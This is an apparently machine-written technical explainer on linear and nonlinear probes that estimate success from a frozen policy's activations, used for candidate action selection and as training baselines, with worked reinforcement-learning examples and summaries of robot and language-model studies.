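# Using probes of internal value estimates to choose a policy's actions

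## Policies, value functions and probes

A value probe is a small regressor or classifier that uses the internal activations of a trained policy, such as a robot controller or a language model, to predict whether the current attempt will succeed. Researchers fit the probe after training the policy and leave the policy's weights unchanged, so the policy is called a *frozen policy*. A probe that predicts well can also help choose actions. In *candidate selection*, the policy samples several actions, the probe helps score each one, and the score determines which to carry out.

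Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, used a probe to help choose actions for Pi0.5, a robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence, in simulated tasks such as pushing a plate. At each planning point, Pi0.5 samples 16 short action sequences. The experimenters run the first five actions of each in the simulator, pass the resulting camera image back through Pi0.5, and score its activations with the probe. They then rewind the simulator and execute the first five actions of one sequence, which they choose partly by its probe score and partly by the simulator's record of reward and success.

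To interpret such a score, we can turn to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions to earn reward over time.

### States, actions and rewards

A *state* describes the situation fully enough that nothing earlier matters for what happens next. An *action* is what the system does in that state, and a *reward* is a number the designer assigns to each step, for instance 1 when the plate reaches its target and 0 otherwise. A *policy* maps what the system observes to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. Robots observe camera images, which rarely show the whole state (a box may block the view of a cup). Much of robotics still treats the observation as the state. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) openly makes this simplification.

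Later rewards usually count for less. A reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the *discount* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now.

### State value, action value and advantage

The *state value* is the expected discounted sum of future rewards from a state $s$ when a stated policy $\pi$ acts from then on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

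$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

The *action value* $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation with the first action fixed: take $a$ in state $s$, whatever the policy would have preferred, and let $\pi$ act afterwards. Subtracting one from the other gives the *advantage*,

$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s),$$

the gain or loss from taking $a$ once, relative to letting the policy choose as usual. Averaged over the policy's own choices in a state, the advantage is zero. Candidate selection needs only the differences between actions available in the same state, so adding a constant to all of their scores would change nothing.

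Values obey a recursion, because the discounted sum from now on equals the first reward plus $\gamma$ times the discounted sum from the next step on. For a given policy this is the *Bellman expectation equation*:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot|s)}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V_\pi(s')\big]\Big],$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ the next state. Replace the average over the policy's actions with a maximum, and the result is the *Bellman optimality equation*, which holds for the best possible policy:

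$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^*(s')\big]\Big].$$

Action values have an optimality equation of their own:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

A set of state values is *Bellman consistent* for a policy if it satisfies the expectation equation in every state. Each state's value depends on the values of the states that can follow it, so changing one value means also changing the values of the states that lead to it.

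### A chain of three states

Murphy illustrates these definitions with a corridor of three states, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, and an exit at each end. The only actions are up and down. Going up from $s_1$ or down from $s_3$ leaves the corridor and ends the episode. The reward is 1 for leaving from $s_3$ and 0 for every other step, and the discount factor is 0.9.

The best policy always goes down. From $s_3$ it collects the reward at once, so $V^*(s_3) = 1$. From $s_2$ the reward comes one step later, so $V^*(s_2) = 0.9$, and from $s_1$ it comes two steps later, so $V^*(s_1) = 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$.

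Now take a mediocre policy that tosses a fair coin at every step. The Bellman expectation equation gives three linear equations in three unknowns (the 0.45 is one half times the discount):

$$V(s_1) = 0.45\,V(s_2)$$
$$V(s_2) = 0.45\,V(s_1) + 0.45\,V(s_3)$$
$$V(s_3) = 0.5 + 0.45\,V(s_2)$$

Substituting the first and third into the second gives $V(s_2) = 0.225/0.595 \approx 0.378$, and the rest follow.

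| State | Value under the coin-toss policy | Value under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 0.170 | 0.81 |
| $s_2$ | 0.378 | 0.90 |
| $s_3$ | 0.670 | 1.00 |

The corridor and reward are the same in both columns, but the change in policy changes the value of $s_1$ almost fivefold. Changing the reward matters just as much. If the upper exit gave a reward of 1 and the lower one gave nothing, the coin-toss values would be reversed, with 0.670 at $s_1$ and 0.170 at $s_3$, and every state would have a value of zero under the policy that always goes down. A state's value is therefore defined only for a given policy, reward and discount.

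The middle state also shows how a mediocre policy's values can be useful. Under the coin-toss policy, going down from $s_2$ has an action value of $0.9 \times 0.670 = 0.603$ and going up has $0.9 \times 0.170 = 0.153$, so the advantages are $+0.225$ and $-0.225$. Down also has the higher action value in the other two states, so an agent that always took the action with the higher value under the coin-toss policy would follow the best policy after one round of improvement. In general one round does not reach the best policy, but Murphy gives the proof that acting greedily on a policy's exact values never does worse than the policy itself. This guarantee requires exact values, so it does not cover a probe's estimates.

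### Imitation, critics and language models

Policies come from different kinds of training, and the kind matters for what anyone should expect to find inside them.

Pi0.5 is a *vision-language-action model*. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes such models as networks pretrained on web images and text, then fine-tuned to output robot actions. The policy is $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$. The observation $o_t$ contains camera images, a written instruction and readings from the robot's joints, and $A_t$ is an *action chunk*, a short run of future actions that the model predicts in one pass. If one treats a whole chunk, or its first few actions, as a single action, the definitions of action value and advantage still apply unchanged.

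The usual training method is *imitation*. People operate the robot by remote control, and an optimiser adjusts the network until its output matches what they did. In the Pi0 family a smaller network, the action expert, sits beside the vision-language model and generates the chunks by *flow matching*. It learns to turn random noise into actions. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, who built a competition entry on Pi0.5, write out the loss, which for a single noise sample is

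$$\left\| v_\theta\big(t\epsilon + (1-t)a,\; t \mid o\big) - (\epsilon - a) \right\|^2 .$$

Here $a$ is the demonstrated chunk, $\epsilon$ is noise, $t$ sets the proportions of the mixture, and $v_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the direction from the actions to the noise. At run time the model starts from pure noise and follows the estimated directions in reverse to reach a chunk of actions. Each fresh draw of noise gives a different chunk, so 16 draws produce a set of 16 candidates. The formula includes neither reward nor success. Amin and colleagues point out that a policy trained purely by imitation can at best match its demonstrations.

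*Actor-critic* training uses reward directly. The *critic* is a network trained explicitly to output values, usually by moving its estimate for each state towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, so the Bellman equation supplies the training signal. The actor, which is the policy, then shifts towards actions with a positive advantage. The outcome of a single attempt is a noisy measure of how good an action was. Replacing it with an expected return improves both data efficiency and stability, according to *Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems* (2024).

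Physical Intelligence has since trained a critic for a vision-language-action model, $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, a successor to Pi0.5. The critic is a separate network that predicts from the observation and the instruction how many steps remain until success. Amin and colleagues use it to estimate the advantage of each recorded action, and give the policy an extra input that marks whether the advantage was high. They state that the critic learns the value of the *data-collecting policy*, meaning the policy or mixture of policies whose recorded attempts supplied the training labels. At first that is the human demonstrators. In later rounds it is a mix of the demonstrators and the robot's own attempts, which is rather like averaging the two columns of the table above.

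A language model fits the same scheme with text in place of motion. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, take the state $s_t$ to be the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action $a_t$ is the next token, a word or piece of a word, and the new state is the old text with that token appended. Reward comes only at the end, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without discounting, the value

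$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s_T) \mid s_t\right]$$

is then simply the probability that the model, continuing from this half-written answer, ends up right. A step can also be larger than a token; for some of their experiments Xu and colleagues cut answers into paragraphs and compare the value before and after each one.

Pretraining a language model is a form of imitation, with human text as the demonstration. Many models, including several that Xu and colleagues study, then go through reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. This gives them a reward signal, which Pi0.5's imitation loss does not provide. But they still output text, and their output layer has no separate estimate of how likely they are to succeed.

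### Activations and the probes that read them

A neural network computes in *layers*. Each layer transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next, and these intermediate lists are the *hidden activations*. Xu and colleagues write $h(s_t, l)$ for the activations at layer $l$ after step $t$, and use "neuron" for a single coordinate of that list. *Look Before Acting* (2026) describes a typical vision-language-action model as a visual encoder, a language-model backbone and an action decoder. A probe can read from any of these parts, but information available in one may be missing or harder to reach in another.

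To build a probe, a researcher runs the frozen policy on many recorded states, saves the activations $\phi_i$ at some chosen layer, and pairs each with a number $v_i$ that reflects how the attempt turned out. The simplest probe is linear:

$$\hat v = w^\top \phi + b .$$

The weight vector $w$ picks out one direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a given state lies along it. Since the activations often run to thousands of coordinates, many of them correlated, an unrestrained fit would exploit coincidences in the training data. *Ridge regression* guards against this by charging for large weights:

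$$\min_{w,b}\; \sum_i \left(v_i - w^\top \phi_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

Zhang and colleagues fit their probes this way, after standardising each coordinate so that the penalty does not depend on the units. They choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, fitting with each candidate value on part of the training data and keeping the value that predicts best on the rest.

A linear probe can only add up contributions. Suppose one coordinate is 1 when the gripper is closed and another is 1 when the gripper is around the cup, and that success requires both. A weighted sum gives partial credit for a gripper closed on thin air. A small nonlinear probe can do better, because a unit that computes $\max(0, x + y - 1)$ outputs 1 only when both conditions hold. Xu and colleagues use a probe of this kind, a two-layer network

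$$\hat v = w_2^\top \max(0,\, W_1 h + b_1) + b_2 ,$$

where the maximum applies to each coordinate separately. The extra power has a price in interpretation. The more a probe can compute for itself, the less its success proves that the policy had already worked out the answer.

A probe can rank states correctly without recovering a value function. For example, a probe might output 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 for the three corridor states under the best policy. This ranking is correct, so a selector that only compares states would always choose correctly. But the Bellman equation requires the score of $s_2$ to be 0.9 times the score of $s_3$, or 0.81, and the probe gives 0.5. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues call their own probe's output *value-like*. It predicts success, but they do not claim that it is Bellman consistent.

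A critic outputs value estimates because its training penalised errors in them. When a probe finds a value-like signal in a policy that wasn't trained to produce one, both the signal's presence and its role in the policy's choices need explaining.

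## What a value probe is trained to predict

A value probe takes its input from the policy, but the labels used to train it determine what it estimates. Two probes on the same layer of the same model can estimate different things, such as the chance of success and the speed of success, so a selector may choose different actions depending on which probe it uses.

### The final outcome

The plainest label is the outcome itself. With $r = 1$ for a success and $r = 0$ for a failure, every state in an attempt gets the label $y_t = r$. A squared-error fit pulls the probe's output towards the mean label of the states that it cannot tell apart. If 7 of 10 such states came from successes, the best prediction is 0.7. The probe therefore estimates the probability of success, without any discount. The *cross-entropy* loss has the same ideal answer:

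$$-\big[r\log\sigma(z) + (1-r)\log(1-\sigma(z))\big].$$

Here $z$ is the probe's raw output and $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, which a linear regression can overshoot.

These labels require nothing beyond the recorded attempts, but they are noisy. At a state with an even chance of success, each label is 0.5 away from the true probability. All the states in an attempt also share one outcome, so long recordings add less information than their number of frames suggests. The main dataset of Zhang and colleagues has 311,719 frames from only 1,400 attempts.

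### Discounting the outcome

Zhang and colleagues use a label that grows as success approaches. For a successful attempt of $T$ steps, numbered from 0, it is

$$v_t = \gamma^{\,T-1-t}, \qquad \gamma = 0.99,$$

and for a failed attempt it is 0 at every step. A 100-step success has a label of $0.99^{99} \approx 0.37$ at the start, $0.99^{49} \approx 0.61$ at step 50 and 1 at the last step.

Suppose now that two attempts reach the same state at step 50, and one goes on to succeed at step 99 while the other fails. Their labels are 0.61 and 0, so regression predicts about 0.31, although the chance of success is 0.5. The gap comes from the discount, because the expected label is a product:

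$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid s] = P(\text{success} \mid s)\;\mathbb{E}\big[0.99^{\text{steps left}} \,\big|\, \text{success}, s\big].$$

A state from which success is certain but 118 steps away could also have a score of 0.31, so the score alone does not determine the probability of success.

The discount can also reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose one action leads to success 90% of the time, 100 steps later, and another leads to success 50% of the time, 20 steps later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, their expected labels are 0.33 and 0.41, so a perfect probe scores the less reliable action higher. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the labels would be 0.81 and 0.49, and the more reliable action would rank first. Some preference for speed makes sense when an attempt has a time limit, and Zhang and colleagues chose 0.99 to suit tasks that allow at most 300 steps and that most successful attempts finish in under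 150. But their selection test measures success, not speed, so a probe could score worse on it because it predicts its label accurately.

Within a successful attempt, each label is 0.99 times the next one, as the Bellman equation requires when the only reward is a 1 at the end. The fitted probe's predictions may not keep that ratio, because regression compares each prediction only with its own label, not with the prediction for the next state. The probe can therefore predict a value that is too high for one state and too low for the next.

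Zhang and colleagues accepted this deliberately. Labels from completed attempts don't require a separate value network, and they avoid the instability that bootstrapping (fitting predictions to other predictions) can cause on features not trained for that use. These labels are noisier, but a bad fit is more likely to reflect what the activations contain than a failure of the learning procedure.

### Whose value the labels measure

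An outcome label records what happened when a particular policy continued from a state. Averaging these labels estimates the value of the policy that collected the data, and more data from that policy does not turn this into an estimate of the best policy's value. If no recorded attempt recovered from a dropped cup, every state with a dropped cup is labeled 0, even if a better policy could pick the cup up.

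Many datasets pool several policies. In Murphy's three-state corridor, suppose that an experimenter records equally many attempts by the coin-toss policy and the best policy, all starting from $s_1$. The best policy visits each state once. The coin-toss policy wanders, and on average visits $s_1$ 1.5 times, $s_2$ once and $s_3$ half a time. Regression weights each policy by its share of the visits:

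| State | Coin-toss policy | Best policy | Regression on the pooled attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 0.170 | 0.81 | 0.426 |
| $s_2$ | 0.378 | 0.90 | 0.639 |
| $s_3$ | 0.670 | 1.00 | 0.890 |

The last column does not give the values of either policy. It also violates the Bellman equation for the pooled data, even with unlimited attempts and a perfect fit. Three quarters of the recorded moves from $s_2$ go down, so the equation gives $0.9 \times (0.75 \times 0.890 + 0.25 \times 0.426) \approx 0.697$ for that state, but the regression gives 0.639. They differ because the state does not include which policy is acting. An attempt that has gone back up from $s_2$ to $s_1$ must come from the coin-toss policy, so its expected return is lower than the average at $s_1$.

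The predictions also depend on the proportion of successes and failures in the training data. In the example at step 50, adding a second failed attempt that passes through the same state would lower the prediction from 0.31 to 0.20, even with the same policy and task. Adding failures to balance a dataset therefore changes what the scores mean.

Zhang and colleagues fit probes to several robot policies, and to image encoders that are not policies, using the same set of recorded attempts. The labels come from those recordings, so a probe on Pi0.5's activations and a probe on those of OpenVLA, another vision-language-action model, predict the same quantity. That quantity may differ from either model's own chance of success.

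### Bootstrapping from the next prediction

Labels can also come from the probe's own later predictions. *Temporal-difference* (TD) learning, which Sutton introduced in 1988, learns from the difference between successive predictions, whereas the methods he contrasted it with learn from the difference between a prediction and the eventual outcome. If the predicted chance of success falls from 0.8 to 0.3 between two steps, the earlier prediction was probably too high, and TD learning can correct it before the attempt ends.

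Xu and colleagues train their language-model value probe this way. For an answer of $T$ tokens with final reward $r$, the loss is

$$\big(r - V(s_T)\big)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})\big)^2 .$$

The first term compares the last prediction with the result, and the others compare each prediction with the one after it. The discount factor $\gamma$ is $1 - 10^{-5}$. Over 16,000 tokens, the maximum answer length, discounting shrinks a prediction by only about 15%, so the target is close to the probability of success.

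Bootstrapping pools evidence from attempts that pass through the same state. Suppose one recorded attempt passes through state X, then Y, and fails. Ten attempts pass through Y, including this one, and nine of them succeed. Regression on outcomes gives X a value of 0, based on a single failure. Bootstrapping without a discount gives X the same value as Y, 0.9. If Y describes the situation completely, 0.9 is a much better estimate. If the cup was knocked out of the camera's view during the attempt through X, 0 may be closer to the truth. In the pooled corridor data, bootstrapping converges to 0.47, 0.74 and 0.94 for the three states. These values satisfy the Bellman equation for the recorded mix of moves, but the regression averages are better forecasts of how the recorded attempts ended.

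A probe that regresses directly on the final reward can do well by recognising easy questions. Xu and colleagues also argue that linking each step's prediction to the next counters this, but the loss does not guarantee it. A probe that outputs the same number throughout an answer has almost no error in the linking terms, so its only large error can be the gap between that number and the final reward. Their main test also applies the probe before the answer begins, when only the question is available.

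Temporal-difference (TD) targets are built from predictions that are wrong early in training, so the targets are wrong too. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes TD targets as always biased for this reason. More attempts reduce the noise in an outcome label, but they do not by themselves correct a bad prediction used as another state's target.

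### Which term the gradient changes

Each linking term contains the probe's output twice, and an optimiser can shrink the gap by changing either one. Standard TD learning treats the next state's prediction as a fixed number and adjusts only the earlier one. This is called a *semi-gradient* method because it follows only part of the loss's gradient. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, such methods converge less robustly than true gradient methods but have generally worked well, including with deep networks.

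If gradients flow through both terms, the later prediction also moves towards the earlier one. Baird proposed a true gradient method of this kind, the *residual gradient*, in 1995. It can guarantee convergence even for nonlinear networks, but it is biased when transitions are random, as *Policy Learning for Individualized Treatment Regimes on Infinite Time Horizon* (2023) explains. The reason is visible in the average of a squared error $\delta$ over possible next states:

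$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\delta]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\delta).$$

The Bellman equation requires only that the average error $\mathbb{E}[\delta]$ be zero. Minimising the mean squared error $\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]$ also reduces the variance of $\delta$, which makes the estimated values of good and bad next states more similar.

For instance, suppose state X leads with equal chance to Y, where success is certain, or to Z, where failure is certain. The true values are 0.5, 1 and 0. With no discount and a probe free to score each state separately, the full-gradient method settles at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25. Y still scores higher than Z, but the difference between them has halved. If each branch has nine states rather than one between the fork and the outcome, the full-gradient method spreads the change evenly over ten steps, and the two states just after the fork score 0.55 and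 0.45. A selector that compares candidates a step or two after they diverge would then be choosing between scores only 0.1 or 0.2 apart, and small errors in the probe could reverse its choice. The semi-gradient method recovers the true values in both cases.

The standard fix is *double sampling*, which draws two independent next states from the same state and uses one for each factor in the gradient. In a random environment, this requires a correct model of the world, according to *Toward Efficient Gradient-Based Value Estimation* (2023). A physical robot cannot return to exactly the same state, but an experimenter can rewind a simulator or restart a language model from a saved prefix. *Full Gradient DQN Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that deterministic systems need no second sample. Appending a given token to a language model's prefix has only one possible result, but the model chooses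 the token at random, so the value of the prefix is still an average over next states.

Training with the full gradient is also usually slower, because neighbouring states tend to have similar activations and the gradients of the two terms largely cancel. *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this problem. It also relays an argument by Lagoudakis and Parr that matters more for choosing actions. They argue that TD solutions may fit the absolute values less closely but tend to preserve the shape of the value function, and that acting on them tends to give a better policy.

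### Averages and maxima over continuations

When several continuations from a state are on record, a bootstrapped target has to combine them. With $u_1, \dots, u_n$ for the next states that the data contain, the two usual choices are

$$V_{\text{avg}}(s) = r(s) + \gamma\,\frac{V_{\text{avg}}(u_1) + \dots + V_{\text{avg}}(u_n)}{n}$$

and

$$V_{\text{best}}(s) = r(s) + \gamma\,\max\big\{V_{\text{best}}(u_1), \dots, V_{\text{best}}(u_n)\big\}.$$

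Jao and Lampinen (2026), in *Value Probes*, fitted both kinds of target linearly to a language model's activations.

The average follows the Bellman expectation equation and estimates the expected outcome under the policy that produced the continuations. The maximum resembles the optimality equation and estimates the outcome of always choosing the best continuation. It covers only explored continuations, so it can miss a better action, and luck can inflate it. Suppose every continuation from a state has a 20% chance of success, whatever the policy does. The average outcome of five tries is 0.2 in expectation, but the expected maximum is $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$, and with ten tries it is 0.89. States that the experimenter explored more heavily would therefore get higher labels even if their chances of success were the same.

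Neither the average nor the maximum is quite the right target for candidate selection. If a selector keeps choosing among samples at every later step, the average probably understates how well the system will do, and using the maximum assumes that the selector never makes a mistake.

### The change across one reasoning step

A state value mixes the difficulty of the problem with the merit of the latest step. Xu and colleagues train a separate probe, which they call a dopamine probe, to predict only how much a step changed the chance of success. At each paragraph boundary, they have the model finish the answer $K$ times. The share of correct completions is the estimate $\hat V(s_t)$, except at the end, where they use the actual result. The target for paragraph $t$ is

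$$\delta_t = \gamma \hat V(s_t) - \hat V(s_{t-1}).$$

If 3 of 10 completions sampled from just before a paragraph succeed, and 8 of 10 sampled from just after it do, the target is about $+0.5$. This target estimates the paragraph's advantage over what the model would have written on average, because reward arrives only at the end and adding a given paragraph always produces the same new text. When a problem is easy for the model from start to finish, every target is near zero.

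The main drawback is the compute required. An answer of 20 paragraphs with $K = 8$ needs 160 extra completions. The difference between two estimates is also noisier than either one. With $K = 8$ and an even chance of success both before and after a paragraph, sampling error alone would produce an apparent change of more than 0.3 about one time in five.

That figure matters because Xu and colleagues train and evaluate only on paragraphs with $|\delta_t| > 0.3$, the threshold that gave the best rank correlation of those they compared between 0.1 and 0.4. The filter focuses training on decisive steps, but unless $K$ is large, some paragraphs will pass the threshold by chance. The probe also gets no training on the ordinary paragraphs that make up much of an answer.

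The probe's input for a paragraph is each neuron's activation, standardized using that neuron's mean and standard deviation over the whole answer, then averaged over the paragraph. The input for an early paragraph therefore depends slightly on text the model wrote later, which a selector working paragraph by paragraph would not yet have.

### Training the order directly

All the targets so far train the probe to predict accurate values, but a selector only has to rank the candidates correctly. *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences* (Weaver and Baxter, 1999) made this point about TD learning. Predictions can be close to the true values and still give the wrong order. For example, if two candidates have true values of 0.50 and 0.60 and the probe predicts 0.56 and 0.55, the selector will choose the worse one.

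Li, Jelassi and colleagues (2024), in *Q-Probe*, compared losses of both sorts on Code-LLaMA-7B, a coding model that newer ones have long since overtaken. Their argument about losses does not depend on the model. They sampled many programs for each of 464 short programming problems, gave each program a reward of 1 if it passed all the tests and 0 otherwise, and fitted a linear probe $q(x,a)$ to the model's activations for problem $x$ and program $a$. Two of their losses are the squared error and cross-entropy described above. A third is built around the selector itself, which draws one of $k$ sampled programs with probability

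$$\rho(a_i) = \frac{\exp(q(x,a_i)/\beta)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\exp(q(x,a_j)/\beta)} ,$$

where a small $\beta$ makes the highest score win more often. The loss for a program is $-(r(x,a_i) - b)\,\rho(a_i)$, with $b$ the mean reward in the dataset. Lowering it shifts probability from failing programs to passing ones for the same problem. Li and colleagues call this a policy-gradient loss.

For data in which people have marked one answer as better than another, they use a pairwise loss,

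$$-\log \sigma\big(q(x,a_w) - q(x,a_l)\big),$$

where $a_w$ is the preferred answer and $a_l$ the other. It falls as the gap between the two scores widens in the right direction.

Comparing answers to the same prompt keeps a probe from lowering its loss just by recognising the prompt. Suppose a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. A probe that recognises the problem and outputs 0.9 or 0.1 removes 64% of the variance in the outcomes, but it cannot help choose between programs for the same problem because it gives them all the same score. Recognising the problem lowers the probe's squared error but not its policy-gradient or pairwise loss, because adding the same amount to every score for one prompt leaves those two losses unchanged.

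Li and colleagues looked for this effect by plotting each problem's average probe score against the model's success rate on it. Scores from the probes trained with squared error and cross-entropy rose more steeply with the success rate, which suggests that those probes used more of their capacity to tell hard problems from easy ones. The policy-gradient probe's scores depended less on the problem, and the probe chose correct programs more often. However, its scores have no meaning as probabilities, so one cannot compare them between prompts or use them to decide that all the candidates are bad.

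### A probe as a baseline during training

A probe can also help to train the policy, in which case the policy is no longer frozen. When reinforcement learning rewards a language model for correct answers, the basic update for an answer $y$ to prompt $x$ follows

$$\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $R$ is the reward and $b$ is a *baseline*, an estimate of the reward to expect on that prompt. A correct answer to a problem that the model solves nine times in ten then produces a small update, and a correct answer to a hard problem a large one. A good baseline makes the updates less erratic without changing their average.

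Baselines usually come from a separate critic or from the mean reward of several answers to the same prompt. A critic as large as the policy roughly doubles the cost of training. Repeated answers leave room for fewer prompts. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, show what this costs. For a batch of $B$ answers with $m$ answers per prompt, the covariance of the gradient estimate is

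$$\frac{1}{B}\Sigma_w + \frac{m}{B}\Sigma_b ,$$

where $\Sigma_w$ reflects differences between answers to one prompt and $\Sigma_b$ differences between prompts. For a fixed quality of baseline, more answers per prompt can only increase it.

Their method, POISE, samples two answers per prompt and predicts the baseline with a linear probe. The probe's input combines averaged activations from the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning with measures of how uncertain the model was about each token. Its label is the reward of the other answer. More generally, with $K$ answers the label for answer $i$ is the mean reward of the rest:

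$$\hat V_{-i}(x) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r^{(j)} .$$

Leaving the answer's own reward out of the training target trains the probe to estimate how well the model does on the prompt, not whether this particular answer is right.

The activations still carry information about the answer that produced them, and this would cause trouble if the probe set that answer's own baseline. In the extreme case, a probe that detected correctness perfectly would output $b = R(x,y)$. Every difference $R - b$ would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. Choi and colleagues therefore swap the inputs. With $\phi^{(1)}$ and $\phi^{(2)}$ for the features of the two answers and $g$ for the probe,

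$$b^{(1)} = g(\phi^{(2)}), \qquad b^{(2)} = g(\phi^{(1)}).$$

The model samples the two answers independently, so given the prompt, each baseline is independent of the answer it applies to. Its average contribution to the gradient is then

$$b\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0 .$$

This holds no matter how inaccurate the probe is. The argument also requires that the probe's weights contain no information about the current answers, so POISE computes the baselines before updating the probe on the new batch.

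The swap made a large difference. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 25.8% on seven mathematics benchmarks before training and 50.1% after training with POISE, but only 40.7% after training in which each answer supplied its own baseline. Training with a probe that reads only the prompt, which needs no swap, reached 47.5%, and training with a separate critic reached 49.3%. POISE's lead over the critic is small, and its more notable advantage is that it needs less computation.

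In a broader test on 17 benchmarks, Choi and colleagues compared POISE with a method that also samples two answers per prompt but uses the other answer's raw reward as the baseline. POISE averaged 58.1 against 56.4 on Qwen3-4B, and 49.9 against 48.3 on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. Because both methods sample the same way, the gain of about 1.6 points comes from using a prediction as the baseline instead of a single reward of 0 or 1.

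Training changes the policy, so the value the probe must estimate keeps changing. Xu and colleagues warn that their probes may need refreshing after the policy changes substantially. POISE refits its probe at every step on the newest answers plus a buffer of recent ones. The buffer makes the fit more stable, but its labels come from slightly older versions of the policy, so the target is again the value of a mixture of policy versions. Throughout the training run on Qwen3-4B, the predictions stayed about as close as they were at the start to success rates measured from eight fresh answers per prompt.

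POISE uses its probe as a baseline, so the probe needs to predict the average difficulty of the prompt. A selector compares answers to the same prompt, so that difficulty cancels out and the probe needs to predict which answer is better. A poor baseline makes training noisier without changing the average gradient, but if a selector ranks two candidates wrongly, the policy carries out the worse one.

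## Checking that the probe reads more than a shortcut

A probe can predict success from information that doesn't help a selector choose between actions. If some tasks fail more often than others, the probe can beat chance by identifying the task. If failed attempts run until a time limit, the time elapsed also helps predict failure. Successful and failed recordings can differ in ways unrelated to the robot's current choice, such as where the objects were at the start. The probe may also detect only visible progress on the task, which a person could judge from one camera image without any knowledge of the policy.

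The main evidence for a value-like signal in Pi0.5 is an offline study by Zhang and colleagues, which controls for several of these shortcuts.

### How well the probes predict

The data come from LIBERO-Goal, a benchmark of ten simulated tabletop tasks, and consist of 311,719 frames from 1,400 attempts, some successful and some failed. Zhang and colleagues fitted linear probes that predict an attempt's discounted outcome from the activations at a single frame. They tested the probes on new attempts at tasks from the training data, and separately on whole tasks that the training data left out. Their measure is

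$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (v_i - \hat v_i)^2}{\sum_i (v_i - \bar v)^2},$$

where $v_i$ is the label, $\hat v_i$ the prediction and $\bar v$ the average label. A perfect probe has an $R^2$ of 1, and one that always predicts the average has an $R^2$ of 0. A probe that does worse than the average has a negative $R^2$.

For comparison, the same kind of probe was fitted to the outputs of DINOv2 and CLIP, two general image encoders. DINOv2 was trained on images alone and CLIP on images with captions, so neither learned to control a robot. Two other comparisons used a random projection, which multiplies its input by a fixed matrix of random numbers and involves no training, and the robot's readings of its body position.

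| Input to the probe | $R^2$, new attempts | $R^2$, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pi0.5 | 0.738 | 0.551 |
| OpenVLA | 0.755 | 0.549 |
| SmolVLA, a smaller robot policy | 0.703 | 0.526 |
| DINOv2 | 0.690 | 0.510 |
| CLIP | 0.675 | 0.510 |
| Random projection | 0.557 | 0.392 |
| Body position | 0.201 | 0.111 |
| Pi0 | 0.304 | 0.070 |
| Share of the attempt completed | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| Task identity | −0.001 | −0.002 |

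Pi0, the predecessor of Pi0.5, is the exception, with a score of 0.07 on new tasks. A random projection does far better on the same data, and other researchers have predicted failure from Pi0's internal features, including in *SAFE* (2025), which introduced a failure detector for vision-language-action models. A fault in extracting or scaling Pi0's features would explain the low score at least as well as the suggestion by Zhang and colleagues that a representation specialised for generating actions loses information about outcomes. Their explanation is doubtful because the score comes from Pi0's vision encoder, not from the part that generates actions, and Pi0.5 also generates its actions by flow matching.

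### Task identity

The task-identity baseline consists of ten yes-or-no columns, one per task. Its $R^2$ of about zero on new attempts means that the average label hardly differs between tasks in this dataset. The baseline could not have predicted labels on new tasks, because a new task's column is always 0 during training. Task identity can also be useful only when combined with the image, since an open drawer means success in one task but is irrelevant in another.

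A probe can easily pick up which task the policy is performing. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes a training method that discourages a robot policy from inferring its task from the scene, and reports that the task could still be decoded from the visual features after training.

The remedy is to compare attempts only with other attempts at the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) does this for software agents using within-task AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen success at the same task. Chance is 0.5.

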